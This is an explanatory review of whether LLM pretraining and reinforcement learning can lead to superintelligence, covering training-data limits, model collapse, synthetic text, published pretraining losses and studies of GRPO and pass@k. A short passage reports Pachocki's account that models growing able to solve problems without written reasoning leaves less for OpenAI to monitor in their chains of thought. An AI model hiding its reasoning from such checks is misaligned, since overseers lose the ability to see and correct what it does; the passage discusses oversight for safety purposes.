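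Developers have accepted this kind of growth for years. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the training sets of notable language models have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010. This happens to equal Dearnaley's $k$. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, it would mean using 5.76 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

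Using a single number for ability is a bigger problem. Ordinary IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score of 240 does not mean 2.4 times the ability of a score of 100. Dearnaley's computational scale avoids this problem, but he extrapolates its limit of 240 from ordinary scores between 80 and 160. Someone with an IQ of 150 does not have a brain 50% larger than average. If a slightly bigger network can be much more capable, the $k$ in the cost formula is far below 2.4. One of the essay's readers also objected that abilities can vary independently. Some people can't recognise faces but are no less intelligent in other ways, and training might raise a model's probabilistic reasoning far above its general level.

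The Chinchilla rule gives the cheapest way to train a model to a given loss, but a model can reach that loss with less text than the rule calls for. By the formula, a bigger network has a lower loss even on the same text, because the second term still shrinks. Developers often depart from the rule. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that others deliberately go far above the rule's 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run, and the smallest Llama 3 model, from Meta, had nearly 1,900. Dearnaley also assumes that LLMs will not learn to do more with less text. He mentions the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that smarter systems will need less data, as people do. Dearnaley replies that people also learn from their senses, perhaps a hundred times as much as from language, and start with a brain that evolution has already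 structured.

Each generation needs a whole new internet only if the old text is of little use to it. A more capable model could still learn grammar, history and most of chemistry from human writing, and use superhuman text for the rest. If the superhuman text made up 1% of the total, the first step would take about 0.06 internets instead of 5.76. Dearnaley expects otherwise because, he argues, a small dataset can bring out hidden abilities or add narrow ones, but making a model much smarter in general seems to take a dataset about as big as the original. He calls this a widespread observation but says nobody has proved it.

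The estimate is too low because it covers only thinking and writing and leaves out experiments. A paper by a simulated chemist is of little use unless someone runs the reactions, and Dearnaley finds it "highly implausible" that thinking alone would be enough. Laboratory work takes equipment and time, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the need for either. Villalobos and colleagues likewise expect that models will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it.

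### Narrow experts as teachers

Another reader, commenting on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, disputes the third step, that only a superhuman generalist can write the next training set. The reader suggests that an AI system of roughly human ability might build narrow superhuman systems, one for each field, and train a general model on their output. In the reader's main example, formal proof, a superhuman prover could help a general model understand textbooks and papers that would otherwise be beyond it, and the model could then build on them.

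The cost of an expert's output depends on how hard its field is, and need not rise with the general ability of the model it teaches. If it doesn't, the cost per token in the formula no longer grows by a factor of $k$, which leaves $k^\alpha$. Narrow systems that learn from their own data have existed for years. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which trained on games against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned geometry entirely from synthetic data.

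Developers already use a version of this method. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the developers of two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni, first trained expert models in separate domains and then distilled them into one general model, which means they trained the general model on the experts' outputs. This supports the claim that a general model can acquire specialists' knowledge, though the method can be useful even if the experts are not superhuman.

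Dearnaley agreed that narrow superintelligence is a much easier problem. He assumes that an intelligence explosion requires ever broader general intelligence, and he accepts that his argument fails if a fixed level of general intelligence plus a set of growing narrow abilities is enough. His postscript makes an exception for machine-checkable fields, so the disagreement is about whether specialized systems can cover the rest of what research requires. It is easy to imagine a system that specializes in proofs or in writing fast code, but much harder to say what data would teach one to choose worthwhile research questions.

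### How much human text is left

The need for synthetic text depends partly on how soon developers run out of human text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the public web by assuming about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, their estimate was about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

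Much of this is spam, duplicates or otherwise not useful. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text that remains after removing duplicates, and that training on the same text several times could have the effect of up to five times as much text. With these adjustments, the 2024 summary of their study gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time held around 15 trillion and, growing 2.4-fold a year, would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The full forecast was that models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, and about a year earlier if developers kept training on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

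Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January 2025 that AI companies had already used up all human-made training data (Rogelberg, 2025, in *Fortune*). No measurement supported his claim, and it is hard to reconcile with an effective stock of data twenty times the size of Llama 3's training set.

The stock may nevertheless be smaller than 300 trillion tokens, because the estimate relies on repetition. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured what a repeated token is worth by training models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. If a model trains on $D$ fresh tokens and then on $r$ times as many repeated ones, the result is about as good as training on

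$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. However large $r$ gets, the repeats are never worth more than $R^{*}$ times the original text. They found that $R^{*}$ falls as models get bigger. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted values put it at about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, so reading the text four times is worth about 3.1 times as much fresh text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, $R^{*}$ comes out at about 0.6, and four readings are worth only 1.6. The second figure extends the formula to models over a hundred times as big as any they trained, so it is very rough. If the trend holds, the largest models gain little from repetition and the stock will run out sooner.

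Other sources of human text are less promising than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. Using them would be a grave breach of privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. By comparison, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough synthetic text, but it is unclear what models learn from it.

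### Models trained on their own output

The best-known warning is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It showed that when each generation of models is trained only on the previous generation's output, the models gradually lose information about the original data. The paper calls this model collapse.

When a model is trained on examples generated by its predecessor, rare things disappear first. If something makes up a fraction $q$ of the data and a model generates $M$ examples for its successor, the chance that none of them contains it is $(1-q)^M$. For something that occurs once in a thousand examples, a sample of a thousand misses it 37% of the time. The next model is then never trained on it and so can't pass it on. Variety only shrinks over the generations, and in the simplest mathematical version every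 example ends up the same. Real training sets are far larger than a thousand examples, so in any one round chance alone is likely to eliminate only the rarest items.

The language experiment used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. The researchers trained it on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it generate a synthetic copy of the whole collection, trained the next model on that copy, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about architecture, but the fifth generation wrote about something that existed in over 100 languages. The models got clearly worse when later rounds used only synthetic text, but only slightly worse when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the real text each time.

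*Nature* published these results as other researchers were finding a way to avoid collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models do not collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. This makes sense because rare things that one generation of models fails to reproduce are still in the original text for the next to learn. Accumulating data is also closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to discard human text after each training run.

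In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. When an image model's errors doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one team called this a collapse because the model had got worse, while another said it had avoided collapse because the errors stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on throwing away all earlier data in each round, but that the loss of rare cases is a real danger.

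Later papers still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse and that keeping enough real data is critical. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical study of models that learn from one another, finds that the source of the synthetic data matters more than its proportion. A model can train on only synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced it learned only from stable sources.

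These studies test whether a model still resembles the human data, and they mostly reuse its output for training without filtering it. Teaching a model something beyond the human record means moving it away from that data in the right direction, which requires selecting its good outputs. If a developer generates a thousand attempted proofs and keeps the three that a proof checker accepts, the new training set is better than the model's usual output. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, and were unsure whether it would work as well where answers are hard to verify.

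### What synthetic data does in practice

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of synthetic text in pretraining, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The rest was new textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords.

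Kang and colleagues found that, with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. The best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%, and training only on rewritten pages was no better than training only on web text. Training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse, and they helped only as a small part of a mixture. The researchers therefore call their evidence on model collapse mixed, because they saw no sign of it with rewritten pages but the textbooks caused the kind of damage that the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so they could have missed slow damage over several generations.

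Qin and colleagues are less optimistic about rewriting. Their formula suggests that paraphrases help small models that are short of text but do almost nothing for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The starting text may explain part of the difference. Kang and colleagues began with unfiltered web pages, so their rewriting also cleaned up bad prose, a benefit that a carefully selected collection would not get. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading ones and judged success mainly by the loss on text from the human record.

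An experiment by Kang and colleagues bears on Dearnaley's third step, that better training text has to come from a more expensive model. They had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same web pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the results. Pages from the 8-billion-parameter model were better training material than pages from the 3-billion one. Pages from the 70-billion model were no better than those from the 8-billion one, and in the Wikipedia style they were consistently worse. For rewriting, then, the cost per token stops rising once the model is good enough. But a rewriter gets its content from the original page, so a bigger model has little chance to use its extra ability. Dearnaley's simulated scientists would have to supply the content themselves, and a cheap model is less likely to be good enough for that.

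## How much ability does better text prediction bring by itself?

The teams that tested synthetic text judged it mainly by how much it lowered the loss. But claim (a), that pretraining alone produces superintelligence, also requires that a lower loss bring more ability. Labs rarely publish the loss of their best models, so outsiders long had little evidence about whether it does. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own in December.

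### A compressor and the methods built around it

Alongside the OpenAI figures, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the techniques behind modern AI's abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor (or, equivalently, a predictor) on a very large body of data. He grants that AI may look from a distance like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each ability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows.

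Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that labs agree on common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

The test text is a fixed set of OpenAI's internal source code, which the company keeps out of training. Weights & Biases, a machine learning tools company, explains this choice in an account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Training data drawn from the whole internet often contains benchmark questions or close variants of them, so a rising score may reflect memory. Private code avoids most of that problem. The evaluators only compute the base model's loss on this code, without asking it to write programs or fix bugs.

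overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also reports Pachocki's point that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures what a network can work out while reading, so it is a fairly clean measure of pretraining but a poor measure of a finished product.

### From 37% to 47%

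A loss $L$ is easier to picture as a probability. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the true tokens is

$$\bar p = e^{-L}$$

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, so it typically gave the true token a probability of 37%. The model that Pachocki says began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

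The gain of ten percentage points from several years of work multiplies over a passage. A loss lower by 0.23 per token makes a 100-token stretch of code about ten billion times as probable ($e^{23}$). The better model could also compress the same code into 23% less space.

Even with a figure of 47%, the model may be almost certain of most tokens, because code is full of closing brackets and repeated variable names that any decent model predicts almost perfectly. If three quarters of the tokens get a probability of 99% and the rest get about 5% each, the loss is 0.76. Most of the remaining loss would then come from the hard tokens, some of which depend on understanding the program and some on arbitrary choices by the programmer.

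The table lists the losses beside two measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's own index, AECI. Epoch AI provides the scores for the first. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the AECI scores and the losses of the last four models.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token | Epoch's index | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 113 to 118 | – |
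| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 126 | – |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% | 129 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | 143 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 41% | 147 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% | 138 | 137 |

### Ability rose while the loss stood still

The loss barely moved between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), while OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch's index. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from this that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

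Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on reinforcement learning. He compares GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss, presumably because they share a base model or have very similar ones, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the larger gap between GPT-4o (127) and o3 (149) and credits much of it to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

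GPT-4.5 comes closest in these figures to testing better prediction on its own. OpenAI trained it without o1's reasoning methods, and it had a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score on Epoch's index. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was nine points higher. Epoch's original rule of thumb was that five points corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon. By that rule, GPT-4.5 could complete tasks over three times as long as GPT-4o could, while o1 could complete tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4o could without any improvement in prediction. Some of GPT-4.5's nine-point gain may also have come from post-training, which had improved in the nine months between the two releases. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three points higher than its predecessor without a lower loss or a switch to reasoning.

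Better prediction brings ability, but for about two years reinforcement learning brought more of it. In Epoch AI's trend lines, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the overall frontier has improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The 6 points include gains from ordinary post-training, so not all of them came from better prediction.

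These figures are consistent with Pachocki's claim, which is about where the ability comes from. If o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, the extra 15 points could reflect ability that the base model gained in pretraining but that GPT-4o doesn't use. To test this, researchers would have to measure what the base model can do given many attempts, or give a weak and a strong base model the same post-training and compare the gains. If two models have the same pretraining loss but different scores, that shows only that the loss poorly predicts what a finished model can do.

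*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) reports that as pretraining improved, OpenAI's models became much smarter even when they did not write out any reasoning. The essay gives no figures for this. It presents the change as bad news, because OpenAI relies on reading its models' written reasoning to check what they are doing, and there is less to read when a model can solve a problem without writing anything down. OpenAI therefore has little reason to exaggerate the finding.

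### Half the pace at a fixed perplexity

OpenAI's figures cover only one company, whose models' loss happened to stop falling just as the use of reinforcement learning began to grow rapidly. Open-weight models allow a broader comparison because anyone can download them and measure their loss directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Ivanov asks how fast such models would have improved if their text prediction had stayed the same.

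Ivanov collected every open-weight reasoning model that had both a score on Epoch's index and an available base model. He left out one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his machine. The remaining 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and then fitted a straight-line formula:

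$$\text{score} = c - \beta L + \gamma t$$

$L$ is the loss of the base model, $t$ is the release date of the finished model in years, and $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. $\gamma$ is the yearly gain when the loss does not change, estimated at 6.9 points with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. So if two base models predict text equally well and the finished versions come out a year apart, the newer one should score about 7 points higher.

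The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast as overall progress, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the 19 models' scores. Ivanov got nearly the same answer from code as from web text. Harsher checks, such as using only one lab's models, sometimes moved the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the error bars of every check.

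By this estimate, roughly half of the recent progress in open-weight models was associated with better prediction. That is much more than OpenAI's flat years would suggest, and it fits the idea that a lab gains most from whichever stage it has recently been improving. However, release date is a crude measure because it reflects every change other than the loss, including better reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought, training on the outputs of stronger closed models, and tuning to the benchmarks.

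The formula also adds the two effects. If post-training makes use of what a compressor has learned, as Pachocki thinks, it should add more to a better base model, so the effects would multiply. Nineteen models over 18 months are too few to show reliably whether the effects add or multiply. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

### The drop in 2026

OpenAI's loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

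Between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, the loss fell by about 0.08, which is more than the first line predicts for its entire span of over three years. After that, the loss hardly moved. The history looks more like two drops with a long flat stretch between them than a slow decline that suddenly sped up. The second line covers only nine months.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the METR analysis, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed about five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three or four months. So OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining,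 apply two years of ordinary human research, and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is what happened, and thinks METR should have included it.

The drop that began in February 2026 seems unlikely to have come from AI systems doing enough of the research to speed up pretraining. Pachocki writes that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027, which is after the drop began. Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries.

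Better data could also have caused the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They measured progress by how much less computing power a newer combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer datasets cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from carefully selected data, since they have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot measure.

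If the drop in loss came from catching up, which happens only once, the loss should afterwards fall only as fast as OpenAI can add computing power and find new methods. If it came from AI-run research, the drop could continue or steepen. OpenAI's chart can't separate the two explanations, partly because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation instead, which would show whether the newer models do better because OpenAI used more computation or because it used the same amount more effectively. It would also show progress missing from the present chart, where a model that matches its predecessor's loss with a tenth of the computation appears as a flat line.

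Ability did not improve faster when the loss began to fall faster, at least at first. OpenAI's models gained 18 points on Epoch's index in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. They gained 8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, which is a slower yearly rate even though the loss was now falling quickly. GPT-6.2 has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2 but came out after GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the drop's effect on ability may show up later.

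The timing of each lab's progress supports the same conclusion. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch's index in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, though many people credit its acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, the biggest changes in the pace of progress over the last three years had little to do with better text prediction.

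### How far to trust the curve

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each model's loss uncertain. But all 13 models were tested on the same files, so the effect of an unusually easy or difficult file largely cancels out when comparing them. The test set is a less reliable guide to how well the models predict anything else.

A subtler problem is that differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can distort comparisons of loss per token. OpenAI switched from a tokenizer with about 100,000 possible tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and a new one cuts it into 270, and two models assign the whole file the same probability, with a total loss of 270. The older model's loss per token is 0.90 and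 the newer one's is 1.00, although neither is better at predicting the file. This artificial difference is two thirds as big as the real drop from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76.

Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If OpenAI didn't, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows, and the flat years were less flat than they look there. The change can't explain the drop in 2026, which came long after it. Ivanov avoided this problem by adjusting his 19 models' losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer.

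Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. One of his objections is that the test consists of code, and developers now give models more code to train on. A model trained on twice as much code will predict code better, even if it has learned nothing more about chemistry or law. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

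Ivanov's results count somewhat against Ord's objection. Across the open-weight models, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, so models that predicted code well generally predicted other text well too. The correlations between individual datasets were weaker, however, and OpenAI's test used a single dataset from one company's codebase. Because a model that predicts one kind of text well may not predict others well, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, from programming languages to individual Reddit forums. A chart like OpenAI's for even a dozen of those kinds would largely settle Ord's objection.

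Comparing loss between companies is even harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI each measure it on their own code. A lower loss at one may only mean that its programmers write more predictably. As oaoage explains, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even within one company, the mixture of training data and the format of the test can change the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is at everything else.

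Despite these caveats, the drop in 2026 is probably real. It is large, the models were given the same text before and after it, and Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. The factor of seven is much less certain, because it depends on where one draws the first line.

### Which abilities come at which loss

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports the abilities Pachocki matches to points on the curve. Fluent conversation is at 0.99, with the model behind the first ChatGPT, and groundbreaking mathematics is at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months, but nobody knows what its models would be able to do there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that lowering the loss could take models past human ability, replied to the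 chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which points.

One reason is that the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, few of which test anything difficult. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole proof about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). If its accuracy rises to 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. That improvement lowers the loss on the tokens that decide those steps by about 0.095. If such tokens make up one in a thousand of the tokens in the test text, the average loss falls by about 0.0001, which is far too little to see on the chart.

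Conversely, a model may lower its average loss by learning a company's naming conventions or the usual order of its import statements, without gaining any ability that people care about. Two models can also reach the same loss for different reasons, one because it understands algorithms better and the other because it remembers common libraries better.

Across many models, the average is still informative. Raschka is struck by how well it continues to correlate with perceived performance, and Lorica notes that it has held up while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A lab that knows its curve can reasonably forecast its next base model's overall strength, but not whether that model will be able to design an experiment. The lab also cannot separate the contribution of the loss from that of post-training at the points Pachocki lists. The model that did groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76 had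 a better base than its predecessors, but it also benefited from several more years of progress in reinforcement learning.

It is also uncertain how much further the loss can fall before it reaches $E$, the floor in the Chinchilla formula. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the loss that GPT-4 could still have avoided. If it were 0.7, the same fall would have removed 71%, and a loss of 0.68 would be impossible on that test. The last reductions above the floor may matter most for claim (a), because by then a model has learned everything easy and can improve only on what is hard to infer. The Chinchilla formula also implies that each further cut in the loss takes more computing power than the last.

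## Can reinforcement learning teach a model what its base model could not do?

Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's models became far more capable while their text prediction barely improved, and reinforcement learning gets much of the credit. If this training only helps a model use what it had already learned from human text, then most of the doubts about pretraining also apply to claim (b), that today's recipe leads to superintelligence. But if it can add abilities the base model lacked, human text doesn't limit what a model can learn to do, at least where a machine can check the answers.

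### Eight attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a collection of problems whose answers a machine can check. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and $r$ is 1 if the check accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. $J$ is therefore the model's average success rate on the training problems, and the formula doesn't include any human solutions.

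Many developers use some version of an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats a short cycle. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ, and the check gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

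$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The result is called the attempt's advantage. Training adjusts the weights to increase $\sum_i A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed.

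The training signal doesn't show which step led to the right answer, so the algorithm adjusts the probability of the whole attempt. A harmless blunder in a successful attempt gets as much reinforcement as the decisive idea. Over many attempts these errors in credit tend to cancel out, because blunders are more common in failed attempts. Most versions of the algorithm also limit how much one update can change the probability of any token.

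### The precedent of AlphaZero

The game-playing program AlphaGo started by imitating human players. Its successor AlphaZero skipped that stage and learned stronger play from games against itself alone (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*). The reward was the result of the game, so training made winning moves more likely whether or not a human had ever played them. Similarly, when an LLM is trained with a proof checker, the checker accepts a valid proof even if nobody has written one like it, and training then makes such proofs more likely. The lack of superhuman authors in the training text, which Dearnaley raises, doesn't matter here because the reward doesn't depend on imitating anyone.

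Reinforcement learning from scratch, which worked for AlphaZero, is much harder with language. When two untrained players choose moves at random, one of them usually wins, so the program can learn from the first game. An untrained LLM that picks from 100,000 tokens at random has one chance in $10^{50}$ of writing a particular ten-token answer. It would fail every attempt, so every advantage would be zero and it would learn nothing. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

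Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that starting from a pretrained model both helps and limits reinforcement learning. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough to earn rewards, but it also determines which attempts the model makes. Attempts very different from its typical ones are usually nonsense and fail. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the familiar approaches that worked, and the model may never try an unfamiliar one that would have worked better.

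### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

To find out whether this happens, Yue and colleagues gave base models many chances at each problem. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers in ten attempts, for example, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

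The comparison covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Chinese Qwen2.5 family. The trained models were better with one attempt, but as $k$ grew the untrained ones caught up and then overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

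| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a model's success rate on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved fewer of them than the base model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing reasoning abilities more reliable, but added no new ones and lost some the base model had.

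The base model could have reached some right answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely got right. It had reached the right answer on seven of these, and for at least five, one or more attempts contained a valid solution. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where guesses seldom pass a full set of tests, so guessing can't explain most of the result.

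The training was small in scale, though. By step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, and its scores on them had risen well above its scores on new problems. Some of the lost variety may come from repeated training on so few problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

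An average over many problems can hide gains on some and losses on others. For example, a model might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A drop in pass@256 therefore shows that training made some rare solutions rarer, but the model may still have learned something new on the problems where it improved.

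The measure also can't distinguish a solution that the base model could never write from one it would write once in a million attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore defines a base model's abilities by whether it succeeds within a feasible number of attempts. Without that limit, a base model could in principle write any proof, because every token has some probability. Saying "the ability was already there" would then be true of every proof and so tell us nothing about the model.

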